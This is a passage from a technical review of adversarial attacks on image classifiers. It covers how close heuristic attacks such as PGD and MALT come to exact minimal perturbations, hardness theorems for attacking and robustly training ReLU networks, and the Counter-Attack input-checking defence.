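| Average excess over the true minimum | 4.09% | 4.65% | 2.21% | 2.04% |
| Smallest and largest excess on one network | 1.51–8.76% | 1.68–9.50% | 0.26–4.42% | 0.18–4.18% |
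| Inputs where the error was below 1/255 | 79.8% | 77.8% | 98.4% | 98.7% |
| Average R² | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.997 | 0.998 |

R² measures how well a linear function of the heuristic distance predicts the true distance, with 1 being a perfect fit. The lowest R² for any network was 0.977, so the heuristics, besides being close, were off by similar proportions on different inputs. They were least accurate on a small, adversarially trained digit classifier, where the excess over the true distance was 9.50% under the balanced settings.

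The exact runs, the strong attacks and the test runs together took about 45,000 core-hours on a computing cluster. The balanced attacks took about eight hours on one desktop machine with an ordinary graphics card. Across about 40,600 combinations of input and network, the average was more than one core-hour per combination on the cluster and roughly 0.7 seconds on the desktop for all seven attacks. The comparison isn't exact, because the hardware differed and the cluster total includes more than the exact attack, but computing time differed by a factor of thousands.

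The accuracy came from combining attacks. The next table gives the average excess of each one alone under the strong settings.

| Attack | How it searches | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic iterative method | PGD without a random start | 10.9% | 20.0% |
| PGD | Gradient steps from a random start | 11.0% | 19.4% |
| Carlini–Wagner | Minimises distance plus a penalty | 17.5% | 10.7% |
| Brendel–Bethge | Follows the decision boundary towards x | 18.5% | 509% |
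| DeepFool | Jumps to the boundary of a linear approximation | 21.6% | 6.1% |
| Fast gradient sign method | One gradient step | 44.4% | 31.8% |
| Random noise | Uniform samples | 414% | 1,207% |
| All seven | Closest example found | 4.09% | 2.21% |

DeepFool was the best single attack on CIFAR-10 but one of the weaker ones on MNIST. Three well-chosen attacks did nearly as well as all seven together, with an excess of 4.71% on MNIST and 2.54% on CIFAR-10. Dropping both random noise and the one-step attack changed nothing. Random noise is a weak attack because a random direction rarely lines up with the weights that matter.

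More computation did not always help. On CIFAR-10, the balanced settings slightly beat the strong ones, mostly because the Brendel–Bethge attack averaged a 51% excess with balanced settings and 509% with strong ones. The strong version took 25 times as many steps, but each was 100 times smaller, so it probably stopped before it got close to the optimum.

### What the missing examples could hide

These averages exclude every example for which MIPVerify failed to prove that it had found the minimum, even with a two-hour limit in the main run. That removed 11.95% of the examples on MNIST and 16.30% on CIFAR-10. Inputs that are hard for an exact attack might also be the ones on which following gradients works badly, and an NP-hardness theorem gives reason to worry about such inputs. Leaving them out could therefore make the heuristics look better than they are.

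Even if the heuristics had found adversarial inputs 20% too far away for every missing example, the average excess under the strong settings would be about 6.0% on MNIST and 5.1% on CIFAR-10. For either average to reach 10%, the excess on the missing examples would have to be at least 50%.

Comparing networks also gives no sign of a large hidden error. On one CIFAR-10 network, MIPVerify proved optimality for only 56% of the inputs, and the heuristics' excess on those was 1.44%. On the three networks with the smallest architecture, it proved optimality for every input, so none were missing, and the excess was between 2.1% and 3.1%. The digit classifier with the largest excess was missing only 3% of its inputs. But this comparison can't show how the heuristics performed on a given network's missing inputs, and they could still have failed badly on a few of them.

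The choice of networks is a more serious limitation. Marro and Lombardi spent about four months looking for reasonably accurate architectures on which MIPVerify would finish, so before measuring anything they had already excluded networks that resist exact attacks. The networks they used are also weak classifiers by current standards, with accuracies of 32% to 56% on CIFAR-10. UG100 shows that heuristics come close to the optimum on small networks that an exact attack can handle, but larger or harder networks could behave differently.

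### An earlier comparison with proved minima

Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, had made a similar comparison on a much smaller scale. They took 10 MNIST images and tried to make the network classify each as each of the nine other digits, for a total of 90 targeted attacks. The network had about 20,000 weights and 72 hidden units. They started from the example that the Carlini–Wagner attack found, then used Reluplex to repeatedly halve the range in which the minimum distortion could lie, until it was less than 0.001 wide.

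In L∞, Reluplex finished 38 of the 90 cases on an ordinary network and 81 on an adversarially trained one. On both networks, the proved minima were on average 11.6% closer to the original inputs than the heuristic examples. In L1, Reluplex finished 64 cases on the adversarially trained network, and the minima were on average 6.3% closer. It finished only six on the ordinary network, too few to support a conclusion.

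The 11.6% gap is larger than the gaps in UG100 for seven attacks combined, but it comes from a single attack. On MNIST in UG100, the Carlini–Wagner attack alone found adversarial examples 17.5% farther away than the nearest ones, compared with 4.09% for all seven combined.

Although the heuristic overestimated distances, it measured the benefit of adversarial training accurately. On the 35 cases that Reluplex solved for both networks, this training raised the average true distance from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. The average distance found by the heuristic rose from 0.042 to 0.18, a factor of 4.3.

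Some errors were much larger than the averages. In many cases the true minimum was 30% or 40% closer than the heuristic example, because the gradient at first led away from it. Random restarts did not help much. When Carlini and colleagues took a small step towards the proved minimum and then followed the gradient, the attack found it. In the 20-input toy network, too, a small step in the right direction is enough, but random steps almost never find that direction.

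This is consistent with the finding of Mądry and colleagues that restarts end with similar losses. They measured how high the loss gets within a fixed radius, where many different points can have almost the same loss. Only a few of those points may lie near the closest adversarial example.

### What a longer perturbation costs an attacker

If an attacker has a fixed limit ε and a heuristic that finds perturbations 4% larger than the minimal one, the heuristic fails only when the minimal perturbation is between 0.96ε and ε. For ε = 8/255, this range is 7.7/255 to 8/255, which is less than a third of one brightness level in an 8-bit image.

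The number of inputs in that range depends on the network. Suppose the minimal perturbations are spread evenly between 0 and 2ε, so that an exact attack succeeds on half of the inputs. The table shows how often a heuristic would then succeed.

| Heuristic's excess | Misses inputs with d\*(x) above | Successes lost | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (exact attack) | ε | none | 50.0% |
| 4% | 0.96ε | 3.8% | 48.1% |
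| 10% | 0.91ε | 9.1% | 45.5% |
| 67% | 0.60ε | 40% | 30.0% |

In the last row, the true minimum is 40% closer than the heuristic example, as in the bad cases of Carlini and colleagues. Even if every input were that bad, the attacker would still succeed on three in ten.

An attacker who can choose among several images loses even less by approximating. With five images, an exact attack that succeeds on each with probability 50% has a 96.9% chance of working at least once, and an approximate attack with a 48.1% success rate has a 96.2% chance.

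The loss in success rate is larger when many inputs have minimal perturbations just below ε, which can happen when a defender has trained the network for that radius. In the tests by Tjeng and colleagues, PGD mostly missed images of this kind, though a combination of attacks would probably have found more of them. Even if an attack's perturbations are only slightly larger than the minimum on average, its loss in success rate may not be small.

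### Choosing which label to attack

On large classifiers, attackers lose more by searching in the wrong direction than by stopping slightly too far away. An untargeted attack usually moves towards the wrong label that currently looks closest, which may not be the easiest to reach. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) describes four CIFAR-10 photographs on which PGD failed despite 20 restarts of 200 steps each, while an attack that targeted several labels in turn succeeded. From most of the allowed region, the gradient pushed PGD towards the same wrong place.

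Trying every label takes a lot of computation when there are 1,000 of them, so AutoAttack, the standard combination of attacks for comparing defences, targets only the nine wrong labels with the highest scores. *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir, 2024) instead chooses nine by their estimated distance. As in DeepFool, the estimate is the correct label's lead over the wrong label divided by the size of that lead's gradient. For example, a label that trails by 2 with a gradient of size 10 is about 0.2 away, but one that trails by 3 with a gradient of size 30 is only about 0.1 away. MALT therefore ranks the second label above the first, whereas AutoAttack would do the opposite.

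MALT computes this estimate once for the 100 wrong labels with the highest scores, then runs APGD for 100 steps towards each of the nine labels with the best estimates. This takes at most 1,900 forward and backward passes. AutoAttack takes up to 9,727, because it also runs an untargeted APGD attack, a second targeted attack and 5,000 steps of a random search that doesn't use gradients.

| Classifiers (all trained to be robust) | ε (L∞) | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Accuracy under MALT | Speed-up |
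|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four for photographs with 100 classes | 8/255 | 36.88–42.67% | 36.81–42.66% | 3.4 to 3.9 times |
| Five for photographs with 1,000 classes | 4/255 | 56.52–59.90% | 56.48–59.84% | 4.9 to 5.2 times |

MALT succeeded on every image that AutoAttack did, and on a few more. On the best of the 1,000-class networks, the difference was 0.06 percentage points, or three images out of 5,000. In two cases that Melamed and colleagues show, the labels that worked ranked 18th and 52nd by score, so AutoAttack's targeted attacks had never tried them. Estimating the distance to all 1,000 labels instead of 100 gave no further successes.

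The reduction in computation is more important than the extra images. The attack matched AutoAttack, a much broader set of attacks, with a fifth of the computation, which suggests that much of AutoAttack's computation on these networks was redundant. But the result doesn't show that either attack is close to the true optimum.

### Larger networks

For large networks, researchers can usually only bracket the share of inputs on which the network is robust. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) describes using the share that a verifier certifies as the lower limit and the share on which no attack succeeds as the upper limit. Ladner and colleagues tested six classifiers that had been trained to be certifiable, and the two limits were up to 14.3 percentage points apart. For the networks in the MALT tests, the attacks give only an upper limit.

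The gap between the limits combines two errors, since the attack may have missed adversarial examples and the verifier may have failed to certify robust inputs. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) found that, for networks that label every pixel of a photograph, the gap widened as ε grew. The paper attributes this partly to certificates that are tight only at small ε and partly to attacks that may miss the worst case.

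On small networks, where the true distance is available, the certificates were much less accurate than the attacks. The fast certificates that Tjeng and colleagues tested were off by more than half, whereas the attacks in UG100 overestimated the distance by at most 10% on average on every network. If larger networks are similar, most of the difference between the limits comes from the certificates. Nobody has confirmed this, and a failed search is by itself weak evidence that no closer adversarial example exists. *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) gives a simple bound for random sampling, which shows that if adversarial examples fill a millionth of the allowed region, 100,000 samples miss them all about 90% of the time. Using gradients greatly improves the odds of finding one but gives no comparable bound.

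*E-Globe* (2026) offers some evidence that PGD can also be far from optimal at estimating the lowest value that the correct label's lead could reach. On 100 CIFAR-10 cases, PGD took an average of 0.002 seconds, but its estimate was often off by more than 0.2. The paper's slower method came within 0.005. This error matters for a verifier, which needs the lowest value, but an attacker needs only a negative one, so reaching −0.1 when −0.3 was possible still changes the label.

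Another approach is to score each attack against the closest adversarial example that any attack found for each image. In the tests by Cinà and colleagues, the best L∞ attack scored 97.6% on CIFAR-10 networks and 99.2% on the 1,000-class ones. In *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026), Scionis, Melis and colleagues used a similar score to choose combinations of attacks for a given amount of computation. With up to 12,000 passes, their combinations matched or beat AutoAttack on 10 of 13 defended networks in L∞ and on all 13 in L1. Some attacks needed only 100 to 200 passes, because further steps rarely found anything closer. But they point out that the gap between current combinations and the true worst case is unknown.

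UG100 gives a rough idea of how much such relative scores can understate an attack's error, which was by more than a third on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. The best single attack on MNIST was 10.9% too far, but it would have seemed only about 6.5% too far when measured against the combination of all seven attacks, which was itself 4.09% too far. On CIFAR-10, an excess of 6.1% would have seemed like 3.8%. If a large network had a region like the one in the 20-input toy network, every gradient attack could miss the same adversarial examples, and the best attack would still score close to 100%.

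## Telling whether a network is one of the hard cases

The NP-hardness theorem doesn't identify the networks on which fast attacks fail. Strictly speaking, no single network is hard, because for any one network and image there is a fast program that prints the nearest adversarial example, even if nobody knows what that program is. A claim of hardness therefore has to be about either a collection of networks or particular attacks.

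A collection of networks can be hard to attack in the worst case because of a few rare members. If fast attacks fail on only one network in a billion, attacking the collection may still be NP-hard, but an attacker will almost never encounter a network where they fail. How often attacks succeed depends on how the networks are produced.

### Random networks

Theorists understand attacks best on networks with random weights. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, studied networks with d inputs, one hidden layer of k ReLUs and the output

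f(x) = (1/√k) × Σ aᵢ ReLU(wᵢ · x).

The label is the sign of f(x). Each aᵢ is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and each weight in wᵢ comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/d. The input x is any fixed point with an L2 norm of √d, so its coordinates have a typical size of 1. The argument that these networks are easy to attack has four steps:

1. The output has a constant size. Each wᵢ · x follows a normal distribution with variance 1, and the ReLU keeps only the positive half, so the average square of a ReLU's output is ½. The random signs aᵢ make the products of different terms cancel on average. The typical size of f(x) is therefore √½, or about 0.7, whatever d and k are.
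2. The gradient also has a constant size. It is the sum of aᵢwᵢ over the ReLUs that are on, divided by √k. Each wᵢ has a length of about 1 and about half of the ReLUs are on, so the gradient's length is about 0.7 too.
3. The gradient barely changes nearby. Moving x by a distance r changes each wᵢ · x by about r/√d, so a ReLU switches only if its input was already about that close to 0. For d = 3,072, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 photograph, a move of length 1 in a typical direction switches about 0.6% of the ReLUs. This changes the gradient by about a tenth of its length.
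4. Near x, the network is therefore almost linear. If f(x) is positive, it falls by about 0.7 for each unit of distance against the gradient, so a single step of length |f(x)|/0.7 brings it to 0, and a slightly longer one flips the sign. This length is below 1 for about 68% of random networks and below 2 for about 95%.

For d = 3,072, the norm of x is about 55, so a step of length 1 is about 2% of that norm. An L∞ step that changes every coordinate by about 0.023 has the same effect.

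The third step is the hard part of the proof. The attack's direction depends on the weights, so the gradient has to stay nearly constant in every direction, not only in a typical one. Bubeck and colleagues proved this for all moves much shorter than √d. Their theorem for ReLUs requires a hidden layer somewhat wider than the input but not exponentially wide.

The same bound shows that the single step is nearly optimal. If the gradient's length is about 0.7 everywhere nearby, no move can lower f(x) much faster than the gradient step does, so no adversarial example is much closer than the one the step finds. For most random networks, the ratio between the distance found and the minimal perturbation approaches 1 as d grows. No fast attack can guarantee this for all ReLU networks unless P = NP.

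These networks would be very difficult for an exact solver. A ReLU is undecided within an L2 distance of 1 from x if its input at x is between about −1 and 1, and 68% of the ReLUs meet this condition. With 200,000 ReLUs, branch and bound would have to deal with about 136,000 undecided ones, while the gradient attack needs only one forward and one backward pass through the network. A large number of undecided ReLUs is therefore not evidence that a network resists heuristic attacks.

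### Deeper and convolutional networks

Daniely and Schacham (2020) proved the first theorem of this kind in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*. It covers random ReLU networks with any constant number of layers, provided each layer is much narrower than the one before. In these networks, gradient descent with small steps finds an adversarial example at a distance of about ‖x‖/√d, up to a logarithmic factor. The theorem holds for each fixed input with high probability over the weights, so for any distribution of inputs, most inputs to most such networks are easy to attack.

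*Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) removed the requirement that layers get narrower. Its theorem needs a constant number of layers and widths that don't differ exponentially. The paper also proved that some limit on depth is necessary. If the number of layers grows as a suitable power of d, a random network's output can be almost the same for all inputs, which makes the network robust to adversarial examples but useless as a classifier.

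The remaining limits on width left open the possibility that extremely wide networks are safer. Montanari and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, ruled this out. They proved that the network is nearly linear along the gradient, the only direction the attack uses, rather than in every direction. This weaker condition holds at any width and for most activation functions.

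Image classifiers usually have convolutional layers, which apply the same small set of weights at every position in the image. This makes the weights dependent on one another and complicates the proofs. Daniely (2025), in *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities*, proved that random convolutional ReLU networks have adversarial examples too. If a network gives each label to a reasonable share of all the rotated copies of an input, then in high dimensions almost every copy is close to one with the other label. The proof does not show how to find the adversarial example.

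In *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Mehalel (2026) proved that a single gradient step of constant length flips the sign of the network's output with a probability of at least 95%. Their proof needs an activation function without a corner, so it covers smooth versions of ReLU but not ReLU itself. They expect similar ideas to work for ReLU.

### What the theorems leave open about trained networks

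Random weights describe a network before training, when nobody uses it as a classifier. Training makes the weights depend on the data and on each other, so their signs are no longer guaranteed to cancel, as the first step of the derivation requires. Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether trained networks stay nearly linear.

Montanari and Wu cite a result showing that a trained ReLU network with one hidden layer is not robust if it classifies every training example correctly and was trained on at most √d examples, where d is the input dimension. CIFAR-10 images have d = 3,072, so the result covers training sets of at most 55 images, but the full training set has 50,000.

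Daniely and Schacham also ran a small experiment. They trained networks with two to eight layers to separate odd from even handwritten digits, then attacked 1,000 images with gradient descent. The images were scaled to a norm of 28, and for most of them they found an adversarial example within an L2 distance of a few units. These trained networks were also easy to attack, although the changes were larger relative to the image than the 2% in the example above.

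Adversarially trained networks fit the theory even less well. Bubeck and colleagues recount that early adversarial training made networks fairly robust to attacks with one gradient step, but attacks with several steps still succeeded, and training against those stronger attacks then improved robustness. The conclusion of the random-network theorems does not carry over to these networks because one step is often not enough to attack them. Bubeck and colleagues describe explaining this theoretically as an open challenge. For now, the only evidence that heuristic attacks come close to the optimum on such networks is experimental.

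### Networks that encode formulas

The networks in the hardness proofs have carefully chosen weights, so small random changes to those weights might make the networks easier to attack. Something similar happens in linear programming, where the simplex method, a standard algorithm, takes exponential time on some contrived problems but is fast on average after small random changes to any problem. This is a result in smoothed analysis, in which theorists average an algorithm's running time over random changes to each problem and then take the worst of those averages.

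In *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, Mojtaba Soltanalian proved in July 2026 that noise does not help in the same way here. The proof starts with a network that has four ReLUs for each clause of a 3-SAT formula. The value of a literal X is its input x, and the value of not X is 1 − x. Three of the ReLUs compute ReLU(v − ½) for the values v of the clause's three literals, and the fourth computes ReLU(A − ⅓), where A is the average of those values. The clause contributes

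⅔ × (the sum of the first three ReLUs) − the fourth

to the output. If every input is 0 or 1, this is ⅓ for a true clause and 0 for a false one. With two true literals, for example, it is ⅔ × 1 − (⅔ − ⅓) = ⅓. Rounding an input to 0s and 1s never lowers the output, so an attacker gains nothing from values in between.

A network of this kind needs a margin larger than the effect of the noise. Wurm's network has a margin of ½ regardless of the formula's length. The number of weights is proportional to the number of clauses, and so is the total effect that small errors in all the weights can have. In a large enough network, that effect would exceed the margin.

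Soltanalian therefore uses a stronger hardness result, due to Håstad. It is NP-hard even to distinguish formulas that have a solution from formulas in which every assignment leaves at least 10% of the clauses false. The network's highest output is m/3 for a formula with a solution and at most 0.3m for one of the others. A threshold halfway between these values leaves a margin of m/60 on either side, which grows in proportion to the size of the formula.

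Each weight and bias gets independent noise with a standard deviation of 2⁻¹¹, or about 0.0005, while the original values lie between −1 and 1. With m clauses, the noise on average shifts the output by at most about 0.009m at any input, roughly half of the margin. The probability that it changes the correct answer is at most e^(−m/8), which is 0.03% for 64 clauses and about 2 × 10⁻²² for 400.

A numerical test in the same paper shows why the margin has to grow. It combined up to 128 small networks of 32 ReLUs each and measured how much noise the proof's bound could tolerate in half of the trials. The tolerable noise stayed at about 0.0011 when the margin was proportional to the number of small networks, but fell from about 0.0012 to 0.0000085 when the margin was fixed.

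The result for verifiers involves BPP, the class of problems that an algorithm with access to random numbers can solve in polynomial time with an error probability of at most ⅓ on every input. Repeating the algorithm and taking the majority answer makes the error as small as desired. Suppose a verifier always answered correctly and took polynomial time on average over the noise, whatever the original network was. One could then solve an NP-hard problem in three steps:

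1. Turn the formula into a network and add the noise.
2. Run the verifier for up to 100 times its expected running time. It exceeds this limit with a probability of at most 1%.
3. Conclude that the formula has a solution if the verifier reports a violation.

This procedure errs about 2% of the time, including a 1% allowance for imperfect sampling of the noise. All of NP would therefore lie in BPP. Most theorists believe that BPP equals P, and if so, P would equal NP.

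The theorem is about verifiers, but the same numbers apply to attackers. Suppose the formula has a solution and an attack finds an input where the noisy network exceeds the threshold. Unless the noise is unusually large, the original network's output there is above 0.3m, so rounding the input gives an assignment that satisfies more than 90% of the clauses. By Håstad's theorem, no polynomial-time algorithm can always find such an assignment unless P = NP, so heuristic attacks must fail on some of these networks, even though they need not find the nearest example or prove anything.

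Adding a little noise to the weights of a hard network therefore does not make it easy to attack. But the noise is only about 0.05% of the largest weights, so the altered networks still encode the same formulas almost exactly. In a random network, the weights are all noise, and attacks are easy. Neither theorem covers networks between these extremes.

A network that encodes a formula is hard to attack only if the formula itself is hard. In the 2025 verification competition, three tools solved all 100 networks built from random 3-SAT formulas. There is no evidence that training on images produces networks that resemble hard formulas. Soltanalian doesn't claim that typical trained networks are hard, and notes that exact verification could still be fast for networks with few undecided ReLUs or large margins from training.

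### Networks trained to hide adversarial examples

The practical test is to run attacks and verifiers on the trained network. If the attacks fail on an image and the verifiers run out of time, the image may be robust but hard to certify, or it may have an adversarial example that is hard to find.

Ladner and colleagues report a benchmark of 60 images on networks with certified training, chosen to include 18 that α,β-CROWN had already failed to settle within 1,000 seconds. In the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN proved 27 of the 60 robust and found adversarial examples for 11. SuperSimple, a basic tool that relies on PGD to find counterexamples, also found 11 but proved none robust. No tool found more than SuperSimple; if one had, that would have been a sign of well-hidden examples. The result gives no evidence about the 22 images that α,β-CROWN left undecided.

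Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, showed that training can produce adversarial examples that standard attacks miss. They wanted to catch verifiers that wrongly certify networks, which requires networks with known adversarial examples that the verifiers' own attacks don't find first. They trained 26 small networks with 10, 25 or 75 inputs. Each had to learn 20 random points with random labels and be robust within an L∞ radius of 0.2 or 0.5 around each point.

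For 10 of the 20 points, Zhou and colleagues also planted one exception. They moved every coordinate up or down at random by between 98% and 100% of the radius, which put the planted input close to a corner of the allowed cube, and gave it the wrong label. Training then pursued two conflicting goals:

- The network had to give each planted input the wrong label, but the training pushed the wrong label's lead only up to 0.01. Larger leads made the planted inputs easier for attacks to find.
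- The network had to give the correct label to every input that PGD found around the 20 points. PGD used up to 150 restarts of 150 steps each. The training kept the inputs from the last 300 rounds, because correcting only the newest ones tended to undo earlier corrections.

After 5,000 rounds, Zhou and colleagues attacked the networks with AutoAttack and with PGD using 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps. These attacks missed 206 of the 260 planted examples. The attacks found no adversarial examples for the other 260 points, which had no planted examples.

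Complete verifiers also had trouble finding the hidden examples. The table shows the largest share that any tested verifier found within 100 seconds, averaged over input sizes and radii.

| Type of network | Planted | Missed by the attacks | Largest share found by a verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| One convolutional layer, ReLU | 40 | 36 | 2.8% |
| Two convolutional layers, ReLU | 40 | 34 | 0% |
| Three convolutional layers, ReLU | 40 | 36 | 3.6% |
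| Convolutional with average pooling, ReLU | 40 | 20 | 25% |
| Fully connected, smaller, ReLU | 20 | 18 | 11.1% |
| Fully connected, larger, ReLU | 20 | 13 | 25% |
| Small vision transformer, ReLU | 20 | 20 | 0% |
| Convolutional, tanh | 20 | 18 | 0% |
| Convolutional, sigmoid | 20 | 11 | 65% |

The planted examples are hard to find because they lie very close to correctly labelled inputs. On one network with 25 inputs and a radius of 0.5, the average distance from a planted example to the nearest correctly labelled input was about 0.00026. A cube that extends this far in each direction fills about 10⁻⁸² of the allowed region. The set of adversarial examples may extend further in some directions, but random starting points would still be very unlikely to land in it. Adversarial training had also removed nearby errors that might have led PGD towards it.

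SoundnessBench shows that a search can miss adversarial examples even after five million gradient steps. It doesn't provide a defence, because each network only had to memorise 20 random points. A useful classifier has to handle new images, and adversarial training on photographs still leaves many adversarial examples that ordinary attacks find. The missed examples are also the few that Zhou and colleagues deliberately planted, and a defender would do better to remove them than to hide them.

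The attacks in these tests also didn't use knowledge of how the networks were made. An attacker who knew that the planted inputs lie near corners could focus on those areas. A network with 10 inputs has only 1,024 corners, so the attacker could start a search near each one. With 75 inputs there are about 4 × 10²² corners, which is too many to try, so the attacker would need a better method. The tests therefore show that these networks are hard for particular attacks, but not that they are hard for every fast attack.

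### What security would require

A defender who relies on attacks being computationally hard has to produce an actual network, usually by training it from random initial weights. This procedure defines a distribution over networks. Security requires every fast attack to fail on almost all the networks and inputs that come from this distribution, which NP-hardness does not guarantee. The defender also needs to generate these networks quickly and needs them to be accurate, and NP-hardness does not guarantee either.

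Cryptographers learned about this difference from a scheme that Ralph Merkle and Martin Hellman published in 1978. It uses the subset sum problem, which is to find the numbers in a list that add up to a given total. The problem is NP-hard in general, but easy if each number is larger than the sum of all the earlier ones. For example, to make 23 from the list 2, 3, 7, 14, one can repeatedly take the largest number that still fits, which gives 14, 7 and 2.

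The owner of the secret key disguises such an easy list by multiplying each number by a secret factor, dividing by a secret modulus and keeping the remainder. With the factor 12 and the modulus 31, the list becomes 24, 5, 22, 13, which the owner publishes. To send the bits 1, 0, 1, 1, someone adds the first, third and fourth numbers and transmits the total, 59. To recover the bits, an eavesdropper has to solve a subset sum problem on the published list. The owner multiplies 59 by 13, which reverses the multiplication by 12, then divides by 31 and keeps the remainder, 23. The owner then uses the easy list to recover the bits from 23.

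In 1982 Adi Shamir broke the basic version of this scheme with a polynomial-time algorithm. The algorithm looks for any factor and modulus, not necessarily the owner's, that turn the published list into an easy one. Subset sum is still NP-hard. The scheme failed because it used disguised easy lists rather than arbitrary ones, and the disguise left enough structure for an attack.

A defender can't conclude that a trained network is secure just because attacking ReLU networks is NP-hard. Trained networks are a special group of ReLU networks, and the theorem doesn't show that the hard cases are among them. In most trained networks, gradients point towards nearby errors, and gradient attacks already exploit this structure.

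### From worst-case to average-case hardness

The gap would close if someone could prove that P ≠ NP makes some distribution of networks hard to attack. The natural proof would be a reduction that turns any formula, however contrived, into a set of typical-looking networks. An attack that worked on most networks would then solve most of the set, and we could use the answers to tell whether the formula has a solution. A few cryptographic problems on lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) have such reductions, but those reductions start from problems that are probably not NP-hard.

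Bogdanov and Trevisan proved that such a reduction from an NP-hard problem is unlikely to exist in its simplest, non-adaptive form, where all the questions are chosen before any are answered. *A New View on Worst-Case to Average-Case Reductions for NP Problems* (2013) states formally that if a non-adaptive reduction took an NP-hard problem to typical instances of some problem in NP, then coNP would be contained in the class NP/poly. Every formula without a solution would then have a short proof that it has none, which a computer could check quickly given one fixed hint for all formulas of the same length.

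That would also collapse the polynomial hierarchy at its third level, which most theorists consider very unlikely. The hierarchy is a sequence of ever larger classes that continues from NP to Σ₂ᵖ and beyond. The theorem applies to any distribution that a computer can sample from in polynomial time, including the distribution of networks that ordinary training produces. Deciding whether an adversarial example exists is in NP, so the theorem covers it too.

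According to *Average-Case Complexity*, a survey of the field, a reduction might still work if its later questions depended on earlier answers, or if it used the attack's code instead of only its outputs. Nobody has found a reduction of either kind from an NP-hard problem. The theorem makes it unlikely that anyone can use the usual method to derive the hardness of attacking typical networks from NP-hardness, so a defender has to assume that hardness separately. It doesn't show that typical networks are easy to attack.

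A defence that relies on attacks taking too long to compute has to assume that a computer can quickly generate formulas that are hard to solve. In *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness*, Garg, Jha and colleagues (2020) considered classifiers on which attackers with unlimited time succeed clearly more often than fast attackers do. They proved that if such a classifier exists for inputs that a computer can sample quickly, then a computer can also quickly generate formulas that almost always have a solution but that no fast algorithm has more than a negligible chance of solving. This is because "there is a wrongly labelled input within ε of x" can be written as a formula, so inputs that are hard to attack yield formulas that are hard to solve.

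Garg and colleagues also built a cryptographic classifier that explicitly relies on the assumption. Each input carries a digital signature, and the classifier rejects any input whose signature is invalid, so a fast attacker would have to forge a signature.

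## Building a defence that checks each input by attacking it

Garg and colleagues' classifier only works if someone signs every genuine input, which is rarely practical for photographs. A defender without signatures can train the network to be robust or check each input as it arrives. Running a ReLU network is in P, attacking it is NP-complete, and training it to be robust is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, so robust training is probably harder than attacking in the worst case. Marro and Lombardi suggest this is one reason attackers keep breaking new defences.

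### Why robust training is Σ₂ᵖ-complete

The proof starts from a logical formula R with two lists of variables, a and b. The problem is to decide whether some choice of a makes R false for every choice of b. Stockmeyer showed in 1976 that this problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete.

The reduction builds a network with one adjustable parameter for each variable in a and one input for each variable in b. All other weights are fixed. As in the proof for attacks, the starting point is (½, …, ½), the L∞ radius is ½, and inputs above ½ count as true. The starting point has label 0 whatever the parameters are. At any other input, the network evaluates R on the parameters and the rounded inputs, and gives label 1 if R is true and 0 if false. An adversarial example then corresponds to a choice of b that makes R true, so the network is robust exactly when its parameters make R false for every b.

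Two small formulas show both outcomes. In each, the parameter sets a and the attacker chooses b. The formula (a or b) and (a or not b) is true exactly when a is true, so setting the parameter to 0 makes the network robust. The formula (a or b) and (not a or not b) is true when a and b differ. An attacker can always choose the opposite value for b, so no setting makes the network robust.

A constant classifier seems to contradict the theorem. If training can set every weight in the last layer to 0, the network gives every input the same label, so it is robust on every input. It can also label one chosen training example correctly. Without restrictions on the parameters, the problem would be trivial because the answer would always be yes.

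The theorem therefore depends on a validity condition, a quick test that the parameters have to pass. The proof uses the condition that every adjustable parameter is 0 or 1, whereas in practice a defender would require good accuracy on many images. Accuracy is also quick to test, so the problem stays in Σ₂ᵖ, but the proof does not show that it is still Σ₂ᵖ-hard under this condition.

The printed theorem states this condition incorrectly. It requires parameters such that, *if* they are valid, the network is robust. Setting a parameter to 2 satisfies this automatically because 2 is not valid, so the answer would be yes even for the second formula above. The theorem holds under the condition used in the appendix proof, which requires parameters that are valid *and* make the network robust.

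This theorem, like the one about attacks, concerns exact answers in the worst case. Defenders can also approximate, as adversarial training does with PGD, but this gives no guarantee about the resulting network. Marro and Lombardi expect the difference in difficulty to matter in practice because "exists, for all" formulas are usually much harder to solve than ordinary satisfiability problems, but they have not shown this for trained networks.

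### Counter-Attack

A defender can avoid the problem of robust training by leaving the parameters alone and checking each input instead. Marro and Lombardi call their version Counter-Attack. For a chosen distance measure and radius ε, it has three steps:

1. Run the classifier on the input to get a label.
2. Run an untargeted attack on the same input.
3. If the attack finds an adversarial example within ε, flag the input. Otherwise, return the label.

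The system can reject a flagged input or pass it to something slower and more reliable, such as a person.

Suppose an attacker changes x to x′, which is within ε of x but which the classifier labels differently. Distance is the same in both directions, so x is also within ε of x′ and is an adversarial example for it. An exact attack on x′ will find x or a closer adversarial example, so Counter-Attack flags x′. Counter-Attack therefore never accepts an input within ε of x that the classifier labels differently from x.

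This guarantee holds even if the attacker has unlimited computing power, so it does not depend on NP-hardness. Within ε, NP-hardness only increases the computation the defender needs for the check. The guarantee also doesn't ensure that the original label is correct. If the classifier mislabels an unaltered photograph and is robust around it, Counter-Attack accepts the wrong label.

In the printed theorem, attacks with a radius "greater than or equal to" ε fail. This is another misprint, since the proof covers radii up to ε and attacks with a larger radius can succeed.

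The toy network from the section on exact attacks illustrates the guarantee. It labels an input "yes" when ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) is at least 1 and "no" otherwise. The table uses the L∞ norm and ε = 0.2.

| Input | Label | Distance to the other label | Counter-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.2, 0.2) | no | 0.3 | answers "no" |
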